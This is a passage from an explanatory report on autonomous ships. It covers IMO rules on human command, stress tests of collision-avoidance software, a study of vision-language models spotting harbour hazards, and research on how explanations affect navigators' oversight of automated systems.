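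The word "always" also causes a practical problem. In the earlier example of the ore carrier, an officer called to the empty bridge would arrive too late to avoid a small wooden boat. If "always" means at every moment, relying on that officer does not meet the standard, however well the software avoids the boat. The owner would need somebody closer to the controls or a remote operator who was already watching.

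A flag state might read the provision less strictly, as requiring only that people be able to take over when the system warns them that it is reaching its limits. IMO lists an alert for a critical system that is about to leave its design domain, but the wooden boat might not trigger one, because the radar is working normally and the boat is just hard to see. On the looser reading, the officer could sleep through the encounter and still count as always prepared. The Code also requires ample time and sufficient information, which supports the stricter reading, at least where a person is the only backup.

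### Responsibility without the means to act

Da Luz worries less about nobody being responsible for an autonomous ship than about the responsible person being unable to do the job, which he calls a capability gap. Suppose an alarm gives a master ashore four minutes to prevent a collision, while two other ships need attention and a failing data link has reduced the view to one blurred camera. Although the company's documents name a qualified master and describe an override that works, the master has little chance of choosing the right turn.

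Da Luz says that to close the gap, masters need information they can understand, time to use it, clear lines of authority, and records that let investigators reconstruct what happened. A company can meet one of these needs and fail on another. It might install better cameras but have the alarm come too late, or provide an early alarm but leave the master and a remote operator each thinking the other is dealing with it. The need for understandable information also raises the question of how far people can follow the system's reasoning.

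The records matter most for fairness. IMO wants systems to log enough detail to reconstruct automated decisions and remote operations, and to keep the data for at least 30 days. Before anyone assigned blame for a collision, investigators could then check whether the master had a realistic chance to intervene. But an owner who deleted data after 30 days would lose the record of a January near miss before a similar one in March, and might not notice that masters were repeatedly running out of time.

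Da Luz wants the IMO to use the Code's voluntary period to test human command under pressure, with failing data links, competing alerts from several ships and attempts to override the system at short notice. He thinks failed interventions and near misses may reveal more than routine voyages. Such tests could show that some masters ashore cannot do what the Code expects of them. The flag state should then require better equipment or fewer ships per master, or put the master back on board. If it only kept the master's name on the documents, the company that designed the arrangement could blame the master when it failed.

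## How AI performs in rare and serious situations

How often a master ashore would have to intervene depends on how well the software handles unusual encounters. The sea trials described earlier provide little evidence on this because they took place mostly in routine traffic. Better evidence comes from engineers who try to make collision-avoidance software fail, and from a Norwegian team that tested whether general AI models recognise hazards that conventional software overlooks.

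The hard cases fall roughly into four groups:

| Situation | Example | Why software struggles |
|---|---|---|
| Several ships with conflicting duties | A tanker in a channel must hold its course for one ship and give way to another | The rules it applies describe pairs of ships |
| Another ship breaks the rules | A ship that should give way turns the wrong way | Its forecast of the other ship is wrong |
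| Lost sensors or false positions | A hostile transmitter shifts the ship's satellite position | It solves the wrong problem correctly |
| Meaning matters more than geometry | A fire, a diver's flag or a person in the water | Nothing connects the object with the danger |

The groups can overlap. A burning ship may also drift across a channel and give way to nobody.

### Conflicting duties and ships that break the rules

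Engineers usually copy the pairwise structure of the COLREGs. *Staying on Spec* (2026) describes software that checks in real time whether a ship is following the rules. The software classes an encounter as head-on if the other ship approaches within 10 degrees of the bow, and as a crossing if it approaches from the right. Each check involves only two ships. Suppose the northbound ship in the crossing encounter described at the start has a third ship coming up on its starboard side. The software can classify both encounters correctly and still have no good answer, because the turn that avoids the westbound ship leads into the path of the third.

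One way to resolve conflicts between duties is to rank them, as Verma and colleagues did by drawing on court rulings. Their ranking puts immediate danger first, then ships with special status, such as those fishing, then poor visibility, then channels and traffic lanes, and finally the ordinary rules for crossing, overtaking and meeting head-on. The ranking reproduced expert decisions in three scenarios, but that is a very small test, and the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves.

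*Auditable and Deployable Multi-Agent Motion Planning via Posetal Games from Legal Guidelines* (2026) counts a ship's manoeuvre as legal if, given what the other ships are doing, no alternative would break the rules less. This gives software something to aim for when it can't obey every rule at once. But a simple search has to consider every combination of manoeuvres. If each ship has ten options, three ships have 1,000 combinations and six ships have a million. The ships also have to exchange proposed manoeuvres, which a conventional crew has no equipment to do. The guarantee of legal behaviour assumes that every ship follows the law. The method can identify some of the ships that don't ("defectors"), but the software still has to avoid them.

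How AI handles ships that break the rules matters because breaches are common in collisions. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency* cites an analysis of 513 reported collisions in which breaches of the COLREGs were the largest contributing factor. Verma and colleagues cite a figure of 56% for the share of major collisions that involve at least one breach. A planner designed on the assumption that other ships follow the rules is therefore likely to perform worst in the encounters that most often lead to collisions. But either ship may have committed the breach, and software that consistently applies the rules would prevent some of these collisions.

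### Tests with two ships and with three

Planners do well when all vessels cooperate. *Interaction-Aware Sampling-Based Motion Planning for Autonomous Surface Vessels in Urban Waterways* (2026) reports ten head-on and ten crossing encounters between two vessels, with no collisions and no breaches of the rules. In one head-on encounter, each vessel planned half of the avoiding turn and predicted that the other would make the rest. This prediction was safe because both vessels were running the same planner. Twenty successes are also compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 14%.

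*Co-simulation-Based Safety-Assessment of Black-Box Maritime Cyber-Physical Systems* (Sitorus, Tràn and colleagues, November 2026) describes a much harsher test. The test simulated a ship with collision-avoidance software and two other ships steered by a second program, which learned by trial and error how to cause a collision. The second program could change each ship's course up to five times, by no more than 30 degrees at a time, and it lost points for abrupt changes. The tracks therefore looked like those of badly handled ships, though few real crews would keep adjusting their course to cause a collision.

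The software tested was deliberately simple. It calculated the closest point of approach to each ship and ranked the threats by time, distance and speed of approach. It then halved the throttle and turned the vessel a fixed angle to starboard to avoid the worst threat, ignoring the other ship until its next check. If avoiding one ship takes the vessel towards the other, such software can detect the new danger too late to do much about it.

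| Software under test | Program steering the other ships | Collisions in 100 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Turns to starboard | Trained against this version | 68 |
| Turns to port | Trained only against the starboard version | 19 |
| Turns to port | Retrained against both versions | 55 |

The figure of 68 is not a collision rate for autonomous ships, because the other ships were trying to cause a collision and the software was much simpler than a commercial system. Sitorus and colleagues also knew in advance that the software could handle only one threat at a time. They do not report how often it would have collided with ships that kept to their planned routes. In some of the remaining cases, a collision was impossible because the attacking ships were too slow or too far away.

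The change from 19 to 55 is more useful to an inspector. The software that turned to port was the same in both tests, and only the program attacking it had improved. An inspector who stopped at 19 would have concluded that turning to port was far safer than turning to starboard, when the attacking program had simply learned to exploit starboard turns. The researchers also tried three learning methods. The one that caused the fewest collisions overall was the only one to cause a collision in a case where the software's ship was much faster than the other two. It sent one of them on a wide intercepting course and then turned it sharply. A test that finds no collisions may therefore mean that the software is good or that the test was too weak to find its faults.

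### Lost sensors and false positions

Christensen and colleagues describe sensor loss and the jamming or faking of satellite signals as technical, foreseeable problems. Engineers can list them in advance and prepare a response, which they can't do for every strange object a ship may meet. But a foreseeable fault can still be hard to detect as it happens.

Radar measures another ship's distance and direction from one's own, so a false satellite position does not affect it. With AIS, the software has to calculate these by subtracting its own ship's position from the one the other ship reports. If a hostile transmitter moves the ship's apparent position half a mile east, every AIS contact appears half a mile too far west. In the crossing encounter, the two ships were going to pass 0.3 miles apart. A half-mile error could make that gap look comfortable, or make a safe pass look like a collision.

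Comparing AIS with radar should reveal the fault, because each AIS contact would be half a mile from its radar echo. Software that does not check for this may treat every ship as two. The danger from rocks and shoals is greater, because the software locates them using the ship's position on a chart, which would be wrong. On Royal Majesty, the correct position was available on another receiver, but nobody compared the two.

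Position errors also carry through to later decisions. *Navigational Safety of Marine Surface Vehicles in Restricted Visibility* places collision avoidance after perception and the prediction of other ships' behaviour, so a mistake in either affects the choice of manoeuvre. The collisions that Sitorus and colleagues produced did not depend on any sensor fault, and their results do not show how many more there would be if the positions were also wrong. Accidents such as Royal Majesty's remain better evidence on this problem than the tests described here.

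### Why a planner handles geometry and misses meaning

To let software follow a rule, engineers turn it into something the software can calculate. *Falsification-driven reinforcement learning for maritime motion planning* (2025) does this for the rules on crossing, overtaking and meeting head-on. In words, its formula is:

if an encounter persists, make the required turn within a set time, and be off the collision course within twice that time.

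The software can check every part of this from the two ships' positions, headings and speeds, so planners are good at ordinary encounters. The formula doesn't account for what the other object is or why it is there.

Suppose a planner keeps 30 metres away from any buoy, and a buoy ahead carries a diver's flag. The planner will pass at 30 metres and record a success, although a diver may be about to surface 40 metres from the flag. A ship that catches fire produces much the same radar echo as before. A person in the water is a very small obstacle, and a planner that detects one may steer around them and continue without stopping to help.

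Engineers could add rules for specific hazards, such as keeping 100 metres from a diver's flag, but these would work only for hazards that the engineers had thought of and the cameras could recognise. The rules would not help with a hand-painted sign warning of a submerged cable, or with people on a beach waving at the ship to stop. An experienced officer might not have met those situations either, but could work out what they meant.

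### Why a detector fails on what it has never seen

A conventional object detector scores each part of an image against a short list of categories. If the list does not include a diver's flag, the detector cannot identify one correctly and may label it a buoy or report nothing. Lowering the confidence required for a detection will not fix this, because the category is still missing.

Engineers also cannot write down exactly where the detector stops being reliable. They can specify a maximum wave height, but Christensen and colleagues point out that the conditions a learned system can handle are implicit in its training data. A detector may work well in most rain but fail when rain and low sun occur together.

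One response is a monitor, like the quick anomaly detector described earlier, that checks for unfamiliar scenes without having to identify them. A neural network turns each image into a list of numbers, with similar scenes getting similar numbers. The monitor compares the latest image's numbers with those of stored images of ordinary scenes and raises an alert if they are too different from all of them.

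It is hard to decide how different an image must be before the monitor raises an alert. A monitor that checks one image a second makes 86,400 checks a day. If one check in 1,000 wrongly raises an alert, the operator will get about 86 false alerts a day and soon stop taking them seriously. If the threshold is raised to reduce false alerts, the monitor may miss hazards that alter the image only slightly, such as a head in the water 100 metres away. Christensen and colleagues adapted a monitor of this kind and tried it on a small number of maritime images, but they leave a full test of its misses and false alerts to later work.

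### The Semantic Lookout study

The paper's main experiment tested the slower vision-language model that takes over after an alert. In the prototype, called Semantic Lookout, the model receives the camera image with up to 15 numbered paths over open water drawn on it. It describes the scene, explains what it means and picks the number of one path, or zero to hold position.

Christensen and colleagues tested 21 combinations of model and settings on 40 scenes from a sheltered Norwegian harbour, ten for each of four hazards: a diver's flag, a person in the water, a fire, and a sign such as one closing off an area. The flags and people were real, but the team used an image generator to add the fires and signs to photographs taken from the vessel.

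For each scene, a person had written a short description of the hazard, why it mattered and what a safe response would be. Another AI model, GPT-5, compared each answer with this description and awarded an awareness score:

awareness = 0.50 × hazard + 0.25 × implication + 0.25 × action.

Each part is scored from 0 to 1. A model that mistook a diver's flag for an ordinary buoy but sensibly suggested slowing down could score 0.25. The best average, 0.87, therefore does not mean the model recognised 87% of the hazards.

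| Model | Awareness score | Average response time | Distance covered in that time at 12 knots |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.51 | 4.5 seconds | 28 metres |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.83 | 5.7 seconds | 35 metres |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 0.83 | 7.1 seconds | 44 metres |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 15.6 seconds | 96 metres |
| GPT-5, medium reasoning | 0.87 | 30.0 seconds | 185 metres |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 0.87 | 59.2 seconds | 366 metres |

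The top-scoring model took a minute to answer. GPT-4.1 came within 0.04 of its score in a tenth of the time, and with 40 scenes a difference that small could easily be chance. On a cargo ship, it would be better to use the faster model and query it again every few seconds.

The grader is a weakness in the study. It was given only the written description and the model's answer, so it could not check whether a detail missing from the description was in the picture. It was not told which company had made each model, but it came from the same model family as the top scorers and might have scored their writing style more highly.

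### Small flags and distant people

The average score hides large differences between hazards. Christensen and colleagues looked at the worst quarter of all answers and calculated how many of the answers for each hazard were among them:

| Hazard | Share of answers in the worst quarter | Image |
|---|---|---|
| Diver's flag | 63.7% | Real |
| Person in the water | 30.4% | Real |
| Sign | 11.7% | AI-edited |
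| Fire | 1.4% | AI-edited |

Almost nine in ten of the worst answers concerned divers or people in the water, the two hazards where a mistake is most likely to kill somebody. Some models missed the dive flag or the person, or mistook them for a buoy. Some detected a flag but did not infer that divers might be below. Others gave general advice to slow down and keep clear without identifying anything, which an operator could mistake for understanding.

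The team thinks the main reason is that these hazards are small and rare. The blue buoy carrying the flag was also an unusual choice. But the two difficult groups contained only real scenes, while the two easy groups contained only edited ones. An image generator may draw a fire more prominently than it would appear in a photograph, or in a style that resembles the models' training data. The study cannot separate the effect of the hazard from that of the editing, so the excellent results for fire may not hold for real smoke on a windy day.

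### Choosing what to do

Recognising a hazard is only useful if the system then picks a sensible path. At least 11 people looked at each scene, marked every path they found acceptable and chose the best. A path counted as acceptable if at least 60% of them had marked it, and up to three paths could count as best. The team ran each model three times and used the majority choice, or counted the choice as holding position if there was no majority. It compared the results with simple rules that ignored the content of the picture.

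| Method | Acceptable choice | 95% confidence interval | Among the best choices |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, low reasoning | 68% | 52–80% | 48% |
| Always keep to starboard | 50% | 35–65% | 13% |
| Always hold position | 45% | 31–60% | 38% |

The model made an acceptable choice in 27 of the 40 scenes (68%), compared with 20 for keeping to starboard and 18 for holding position. That is encouraging, but the confidence intervals overlap. The model's result was also the best of 21 combinations tested on these same scenes, and choosing the best result afterwards tends to overstate performance, so it would probably do a little worse on new scenes. The software also helped the simple rules by first removing paths that led into the shore, and a commercial system with radar would be a stronger competitor than any of these rules.

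In the other 13 scenes, the model chose something that too few people accepted. Not all of those choices would have caused an accident, since some may only have been too cautious. Still, the models were clearly better at describing a danger than at finding the right way past it. A shipowner also could not buy one system with all the best figures, because they come from different models. The configuration with the highest awareness score took 59 seconds, the one with the best choices took 16, and the fastest of the high scorers on awareness was a third configuration.

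For the ten fire scenes, the team simulated the vessel following the chosen path at one knot. After a minute, it was on average 3.5 metres further from the fire than at the start. Holding course would have brought it 4.3 metres closer, and keeping to starboard 2.9 metres closer. One scene, with a gain of 19.5 metres, accounts for more than half of the total gain. The other nine averaged about 1.7 metres, which is too little to escape a burning ship. The simulation also assumed that the fire did not move.

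Finally, the team took the system to sea for five runs past a diver's flag. In the run the paper describes, the model identified the flag, warned that divers might be in the water, and chose a path down the middle of the channel. An operator ashore then took control with a joystick and brought the vessel to the dock. All the equipment worked, but the model took about 30 seconds to answer. A person also raised the alert by hand each time, so the runs did not test whether the system would have noticed the flag by itself.

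The tests took place in one harbour with a single forward-facing camera, and did not cover night, glare, rain, spray or hazards outside the camera's view. The study gives good reason to think that general AI models can add something that planners lack, but it is much too small to show that these models can replace a lookout.

### What newer models may change

Newer models have replaced all of those in the study, so its scores show what AI could do in 2025, and current models would probably do better. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence on which weaknesses remain. The researchers gave 18 models 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. They developed the questions from ones that at least one of five recent models had got wrong at least once in four tries, so the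 questions are harder for AI than a random selection of easy questions would be.

The five best models answered 96% to 98% of questions correctly on a single try. When Kelly and colleagues required consistently correct answers across repeated tries and close variants of the same question, the average fell to 85.8%, with scores ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%. All five models could solve every group of questions at least some of the time, so their failures came mostly from inconsistency.

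Whether inconsistency is dangerous on a ship depends on how the errors occur. Suppose a model misses a diver's flag half the time, but each look is independent. Over four looks, the chance that it notices the flag at least once is

1 − 0.5⁴ ≈ 94%.

If the model misses the flag because only a few pixels of it are visible, it will probably miss it on all four looks, and asking again won't help until the ship is closer. Repeated looks can also make a mistake more likely, because each one is another chance for error. If its errors are independent, a model that is right 97% of the time about whether the water ahead is clear will be right four times in a row only about 89% of the time.

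Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers in *Humanity's First Exam*, and giving the models more time to reason helped far less with pictures than with text. GPT-5 showed a similar pattern in the harbour, where raising its reasoning from minimal to high increased its average awareness score by only about 0.03. Christensen and colleagues found, however, that the slower reasoning models tended to do better on diver's flags. More reasoning cannot make up for a swimmer the model has not detected, so for small and distant hazards, a better camera or a thermal sensor may help more than a more capable model.

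None of the example questions that Kelly and colleagues give is about ships, and a score of 97% on questions about mugs and neon signs does not measure how likely a model is to spot a swimmer. Running the newest models on the 40 harbour scenes would test this more directly and take little effort.

### How people do in the same situations

Software made an acceptable choice in 68% of scenes, but these studies do not show how often a real officer would do so. The Semantic Lookout study used people's judgments to define which choices were acceptable, but did not score people on the same task. Those people studied a still picture with the paths already drawn on it, whereas a watchkeeper has to notice a flag while doing several other things. They also disagreed among themselves, so the team allowed more than one best answer. A fairer target than 100% would be how often one person's choice is among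 those the rest of the group accepts.

Accident figures don't show how often officers fail when two ships converge on them or a diver surfaces ahead because, as Porathe and colleagues noted, they omit the dangers that crews deal with successfully. Verma and colleagues cite research in which even certified officers misinterpreted important rules under stress. The human standard is therefore certainly below perfection, but nobody can calculate from this research how far below.

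Researchers could use a bridge simulator to test officers on the 100 three-ship cases that Sitorus and colleagues used. Unlike the software, the officers could call the other ships by radio or realise that both were behaving very strangely. They would also have an unfair advantage, because the program steering the other ships had learned to exploit the way the software steered. When the software merely turned the other way, collisions fell from 68 to 19. For a fair comparison, the researchers would have to train the program against the officers as well.

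## Whether people can follow and check the system's reasoning

If an officer turned the wrong way in such a simulator, researchers could ask why. The answer might be incomplete, but they could question it. Those who argue for keeping people in the loop want software to provide reasoning that people can check in much the same way. The requirements depend on who is checking and what kind of mistake they need to find.

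In *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (2022), van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir call an automated system transparent if it shows its user what it is doing, why, and what it will do next. Designers can also show what the system has detected and how sure it is. Each kind of information can expose a different error:

| What the display shows | Example from the crossing encounter | Error it could expose |
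|---|---|---|
| What the system has detected | One ship, 4.2 miles away, heading west at 9 knots | The system has missed a boat |
| What it will do next | Turn 40 degrees to starboard in one minute | The new course leads towards a shoal |
| Why | The other ship is to starboard, so Rule 15 applies | The system has applied the wrong rule |
| How sure it is | 95% confident that the object is a cargo ship | The object is unlike anything in the training data |

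A confidence figure helps only if it falls when the system is likely to be wrong, and engineers can't count on that in unfamiliar scenes. A display can also show one kind of information without the others. For example, an autopilot shows the course it will steer but not the reason for it.

### What a supervisor, an inspector and an investigator need

A watchkeeper deciding whether to stop a turn has between a few seconds and a few minutes, and needs one or two facts to compare with the radar or the view from the window. An inspector who approves the system for a flag state has weeks, and wants to know how it will behave in encounters that nobody has tested. An accident investigator wants to know exactly what data the software received and what it did at a particular moment.

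The same record seldom suits all three. A file listing the score of every manoeuvre the planner considered would be invaluable to the investigator but useless to somebody with 20 seconds to act, as some participants had in Veitch and colleagues' experiment. That person could use a message such as "turning to avoid ship on starboard bow", but it would be of little use to the investigator. Whether a system is explainable therefore depends on who needs the explanation and how much time they have.

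### Whether a learned system can meet the Code

Paragraph 10.4 of the MASS Code, IMO's main provision on this subject, calls for transparency and explainability throughout the software's working life and "for all decision-making processes".

A conventional planner can meet this literally, because an engineer can see how much each part of a manoeuvre's score contributed to the decision.

Engineers can save and repeat every calculation made by a neural network that recognises ships, but nobody can tell from millions of multiplications why it mistook a boat for a wave. Some techniques highlight the parts of a picture that most influenced the result, but this is only a partial explanation. A vision-language model can write reasons for its choice in plain English, but those reasons are another output and may not describe what determined the choice. In the Semantic Lookout study, some answers gave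 sensible general advice without identifying the hazard.

Read literally, then, paragraph 10.4 requires something that a learned system cannot yet provide. The second sentence is easier to satisfy. In it, IMO says that relevant personnel should have an appropriate understanding of the technology, how its makers developed it and how it operates, and that others should be able to audit the methods, data sources and documents. A manufacturer can supply all of this for a neural network, but an inspector could know which photographs went into the training data and still not know why the network missed a particular boat.

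IMO probably intended the looser reading. It wanted the Code to be neutral between technologies and to avoid unintended barriers to new ones, and the literal reading would exclude most modern image recognition. IMO would do better to settle this before the Code becomes binding, because two flag states could currently reach opposite conclusions about the same camera system.

Under a separate provision, 10.7, supervisors should receive "accurate, timely, sufficient and unambiguous information" and be able to check the accuracy of the system's output at any time during operations. The provision mainly concerns what the system is doing and how well, and does not require a reason for each manoeuvre.

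### Logs that let investigators test a reason

A learned system can meet the logging rules in 9.10 much more easily. Besides the detailed record and the 30-day minimum described earlier, IMO wants ships to protect data stored on board during an accident, and owners to give it to the flag state and investigators on request. The existing rules on voyage data recorders, the ship's equivalent of an aircraft's black box, also apply.

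If the owner has kept the sensor data, investigators can rerun the software on it, changing one thing at a time. For example, if the ship turned towards a reef and the software's stated reason was a buoy ahead, they can erase the buoy from the data and see whether the software still turns the ship. This tells them more than the stated reason does, and it works even when nobody can interpret the network's internal numbers.

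The storage is affordable. Eight cameras that each produce 4 megabits a second would fill about 10 terabytes in 30 days. The owner must also keep the exact version of the software, which the logging rules do not cover. Otherwise, an update installed after the accident could make the replay misleading.

### What studies with navigators have measured

Most research on explanations for navigators measures how well they understand the system or how much they like it. In *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness, Mental Workload*, van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues had 34 navigators interpret the displays of a collision-avoidance system in 16 traffic situations. The displays had four levels of transparency, each showing a different amount of the system's decisions, planned actions, reasoning and input data.

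Navigators who were shown more information understood the situation better and did not report a heavier workload. With enough information, busy traffic no longer reduced how well they understood the system's reasoning. But when the display included that reasoning, they took longer to work out what the system had decided and planned to do. A few extra seconds hardly matter fifteen minutes before a crossing, but they could use up much of the available time in an emergency takeover.

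Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, tested several layers of labels, diagrams and simulations on nautical students and licensed navigators. Participants preferred the layers that helped them predict what would happen next, but the layers did not improve every aspect of their awareness, and the researchers observed a tendency towards passive decision-making. This is worrying if the person is there to catch the system's mistakes, because a clearer display could make it easier to watch passively.

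In a smaller study, *Why This Avoidance Maneuver?*, Jose, Madsen and colleagues (2026) showed four experienced officers videos of four encounters, which they could pause and rewind. The officers could accept or decline each manoeuvre the system proposed, and were given explanations comparing it with the original course and one alternative. They rated the explanations as useful for understanding the system, but thought they added to the work of supervising it. One officer ignored them in the simplest encounter because the proposed track on the map was clear enough.

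All four officers accepted the proposals in the two encounters with a single ship. When two ships approached head-on, three officers declined the proposal. They wanted to contact the other ships and choose the alternative shown on the display, although it would break one of the COLREGs. The study had no comparison group without explanations, so it cannot show whether the explanations changed anyone's decision. Jose and colleagues also warn that some of the officers' enthusiasm may have come from novelty.

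*Understanding Operator Attitudes Toward AI-Supported Decision Making in Maritime Operations* (2026), a survey from Antwerp by Jirak and colleagues, reached more people but tested less. It collected 66 complete responses, about half of them from captains and watchkeepers. Participants looked at still pictures of two encounters and described what they would do. They then saw an assistant's decision, with scores for how much speed and rudder had influenced it. Trust was about the same in the simple encounter and the crowded one, and participants generally disagreed that the assistant had changed what they intended to do.

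That offers limited reassurance, because the assistant was always right and most participants had already judged the encounters correctly, so they had little reason to change their minds. The survey could not show whether they would have followed bad advice. Their comments suggest they had thought about the risk. Several feared that junior officers would stop judging traffic for themselves, or that a failed sensor would lead to wrong advice.

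The reviews reached broadly similar conclusions. Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir found 17 experiments from safety-critical work, more than half of them military and none on ships. Transparency usually helped, though its effects on performance varied with the task and the type of system. Ranjan, Kulkarni and Musharraf (2025), in *Potential of explanations in enhancing trust*, looked for lessons in research on self-driving vehicles and found that explanations consistently improved understanding and usually reduced anxiety. Lower anxiety benefits passengers but is not always desirable in an officer supervising a ship, who sometimes has good reason to be anxious.

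In the industrial plant experiments behind *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, transparency helped operators when the automation controlled individual components. The benefit did not reappear when the automation carried out whole procedures. Software that chooses a ship's manoeuvres is closer to the second case, so designers have reason to be cautious about expecting the same benefit.

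### Whether explanations led to better decisions

*Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) measured which manoeuvres people chose, and how safe those manoeuvres were, in a simplified collision-avoidance game where an aid recommended turning left or right. The participants in the first experiment were 72 psychology students using their own computers. They had to turn on 32 trials, and the aid was wrong on four of those.

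In an earlier version of the game, students followed the aid 71% of the time. They were especially reluctant to follow it when it recommended a left turn, which went against the rule they had learned about passing behind the other ship. Yet those who followed the aid passed, on average, more than twice as far from the other ship as those who did not. Pharmer and colleagues then told new students that the aid weighed safety, efficiency and the collision regulations. These students followed it more often and steered more safely.

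The comparison is flawed because the researchers changed the aid's advice at the same time as they explained it. The earlier version had not taken the regulations into account, so some of the improvement may have come from recommendations that better matched what students had just learned.

A second experiment tested confidence estimates more directly by showing them to half the participants. The estimates did not change how often people followed the aid or how safely they steered. In both experiments, reported trust was only weakly related to behaviour, so the trust questionnaires in other studies are a poor guide to what officers would do.

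Following good advice more often is also different from catching bad advice. A student who always obeyed the aid would have been right on 28 of 32 trials and caught none of its four errors. Here is an invented example with 100 proposed manoeuvres, ten of them dangerous:

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Good proposals accepted, out of 90 | 70 | 88 |
| Dangerous proposals rejected, out of 10 | 7 | 4 |
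| Correct decisions in total | 77 | 92 |
| Dangerous manoeuvres carried out | 3 | 6 |

The explanations raise the share of correct decisions from 77% to 92% but double the number of dangerous manoeuvres. The increase in dangerous manoeuvres matters more on a ship, because an unnecessary override usually wastes a few minutes, while a missed error may kill people. A researcher who reported only the share of correct decisions would recommend the explanations despite this risk.

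### Explanations that sound right and are wrong

The main objection to relying on explanations is that a false one can be as persuasive as a true one. This concern is usually raised about learned systems, but a system built from readable rules can also produce a false explanation. El-Mihoub, Tholen and colleagues describe a rule-based system in *Logic Programming for Developing an Interactive Explainable Naval Decision Support System*. They wrote its main rules for ship encounters in a logic programming language. Each recommendation follows from a list of recorded facts, which the navigator can read in full or as a short summary.

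One of the sample summaries gets Rule 15 backwards. It places the other ship to port and concludes that the navigator's own ship must give way, but the rule requires this when the other ship is to starboard. The facts listed beside the summary fit a ship to starboard, so the recommendation appears to be right and its explanation wrong. This can happen because the software inserts ships' names into sentences that a programmer wrote in advance, and a wording error does not affect the decision.

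An experienced officer would probably notice a mistake in the system's summary, but a tired or junior one might accept the summary because it cites a rule by number, or might reject a correct manoeuvre. A language model has many more opportunities to make such mistakes because it composes new sentences each time, and nobody can proofread its explanations beforehand.

Developers can make this worse by treating trust as the goal. Marine Link's *Explainable AI for Autonomous Ship Navigation Aims to Increase Trust* (2025) reports on work at Osaka Metropolitan University to help users understand and trust AI navigation systems. More trust is an improvement only if people trusted the system too little before. If a system is unreliable in fog, a good explanation should make the officer trust it less in those conditions.

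### A display that catches an error and one that does not

An explanation can also be entirely true and fail to expose the error. Return to the northbound ship in the crossing encounter, fifteen minutes in. The system proposes a 40-degree turn to starboard, which would take the ship 2.0 miles clear of the westbound ship. The watchkeeper wonders why it does not slow to 6 knots instead, which would leave 1.7 miles. With invented scores, where lower is better, the planner's comparison might be:

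| Cost | Turn to starboard | Slow to 6 knots |
|---|---|---|
| Risk of collision | 2 | 5 |
| Breaking the COLREGs | 0 | 0 |
| Leaving the planned course | 4 | 0 |
| Leaving the planned speed | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 6 | 7 |

Jose and colleagues' method selects the criterion on which the chosen manoeuvre has the biggest advantage. Here that is the risk of collision, where the turn is better by 3. The watchkeeper would therefore read that the turn passes further from the other ship. This explanation is true and quick to read, but it leaves out that slowing down did better on keeping to the planned course and that the totals were close. The researchers show only one criterion to avoid overloading the supervisor, but a supervisor who knew the decision was close might examine it more carefully.

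Suppose a small wooden fishing boat lies 2 miles away on the new course. The radar picks up a faint echo, but the tracking software discards it as a wave. The ship would reach the boat in ten minutes. The planner's scores do not include the boat, so the explanation stays the same and is still true. In the study by Jose and colleagues, the system had the exact positions of the other ships, so the officers never faced this kind of error.

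A second display draws the proposed course over the unprocessed radar picture and marks every object the system is tracking. The faint echo lies on the course line but has no mark, and the watchkeeper has several minutes to check it with binoculars. The display works because it lets a person compare what the system has detected with evidence the system has not filtered, even though it gives no reason for the turn. An operator ashore would get the same benefit only if the data link carried the unprocessed radar picture.

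Reasons are more useful for catching a misapplied rule. Suppose the system holds its course because it concludes that a ship to port must give way under Rule 15, but the watchkeeper sees that the other ship is displaying the shapes of a vessel engaged in fishing. A power-driven ship normally has to keep clear of a fishing vessel, whichever side it is on. The radar marks both ships correctly, so only a line of text naming the rule and the assumed type of ship would reveal the mistake.

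It would therefore make sense to show a supervisor the detections and planned track at all times, with a brief reason on request. Jose and colleagues suggest explanations on demand for a similar reason. *Review of Explainable Decision Support and Adaptive Human-Machine Interfaces for Automation Transparency*, which covers 100 studies, goes further and proposes that software estimate the operator's state and adjust what it explains. That could reduce overload, but if the estimate were wrong, the display might leave out information the operator needed.

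### Explanations or tests

An owner could argue that explanations are a distraction and that inspectors should judge a system by how it behaves. If one system avoids 9,999 hazards in 10,000 for reasons nobody understands, and another avoids 9,900 and explains each decision perfectly, a fishing crew is safer near the first. Testers can count collisions and measure passing distances, but a good explanation is hard to define. The mixed results for explanations so far strengthen this argument.

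The argument is convincing if the 10,000 hazards in the test resemble those the ship will meet. But tests cover only situations that somebody thought to include, and somebody has to decide which answers are correct. El-Mihoub and colleagues show how much can depend on that. They ran their system on a standard set of 55 traffic situations, and with suitable settings it correctly identified all 101 encounters between pairs of ships.

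The COLREGs do not specify how many degrees from the bow still count as "ahead", which affects whether an encounter is head-on or crossing. Navigators' training suggests about 10 degrees on either side, while the test set used 5 for head-on encounters. One version of the system scored 100% only when the researchers set the angle between 7.25 and 8.75 degrees. It missed some crossings when the angle was wider and some head-on encounters when it was narrower. The perfect score is therefore partly due to an angle that suited the test encounters.

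An inspector who can read the rules will quickly find that angle and ask for extra tests with ships at 9 or 10 degrees, which someone who sees only the score would not know to request. Similarly, Sitorus and colleagues knew that their collision-avoidance software dealt with one threat at a time, so they attacked it with two ships. Knowing how a system works is most valuable here for predicting where it is likely to fail.

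Inspectors know less about how a neural network reaches its decisions, so they need more tests. They can still check each explanation it gives. If a model's stated reason for slowing the ship is a diver's flag, they can remove the flag from the picture and run the model again. If the model still slows the ship, the flag was not needed for that decision, and the ship may not slow down for the next diver's flag.

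IMO asks for explainability and for testing, including simulations and trials of components and whole systems. Remote operators should also take part in realistic trials before the system is certified. Owners could use those trials to measure how many wrong manoeuvres experienced operators stop with and without explanations. A European research project listed on CORDIS, the EU's research database, plans part of this test. Participants in a bridge simulator will navigate by hand, then supervise an autonomous passage that includes a deliberately flawed decision. The researchers would also need to give half the participants a plausible explanation for that decision and compare how often each group intervenes, to find out whether explanations help.

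## What the ship does when the system reaches its limits

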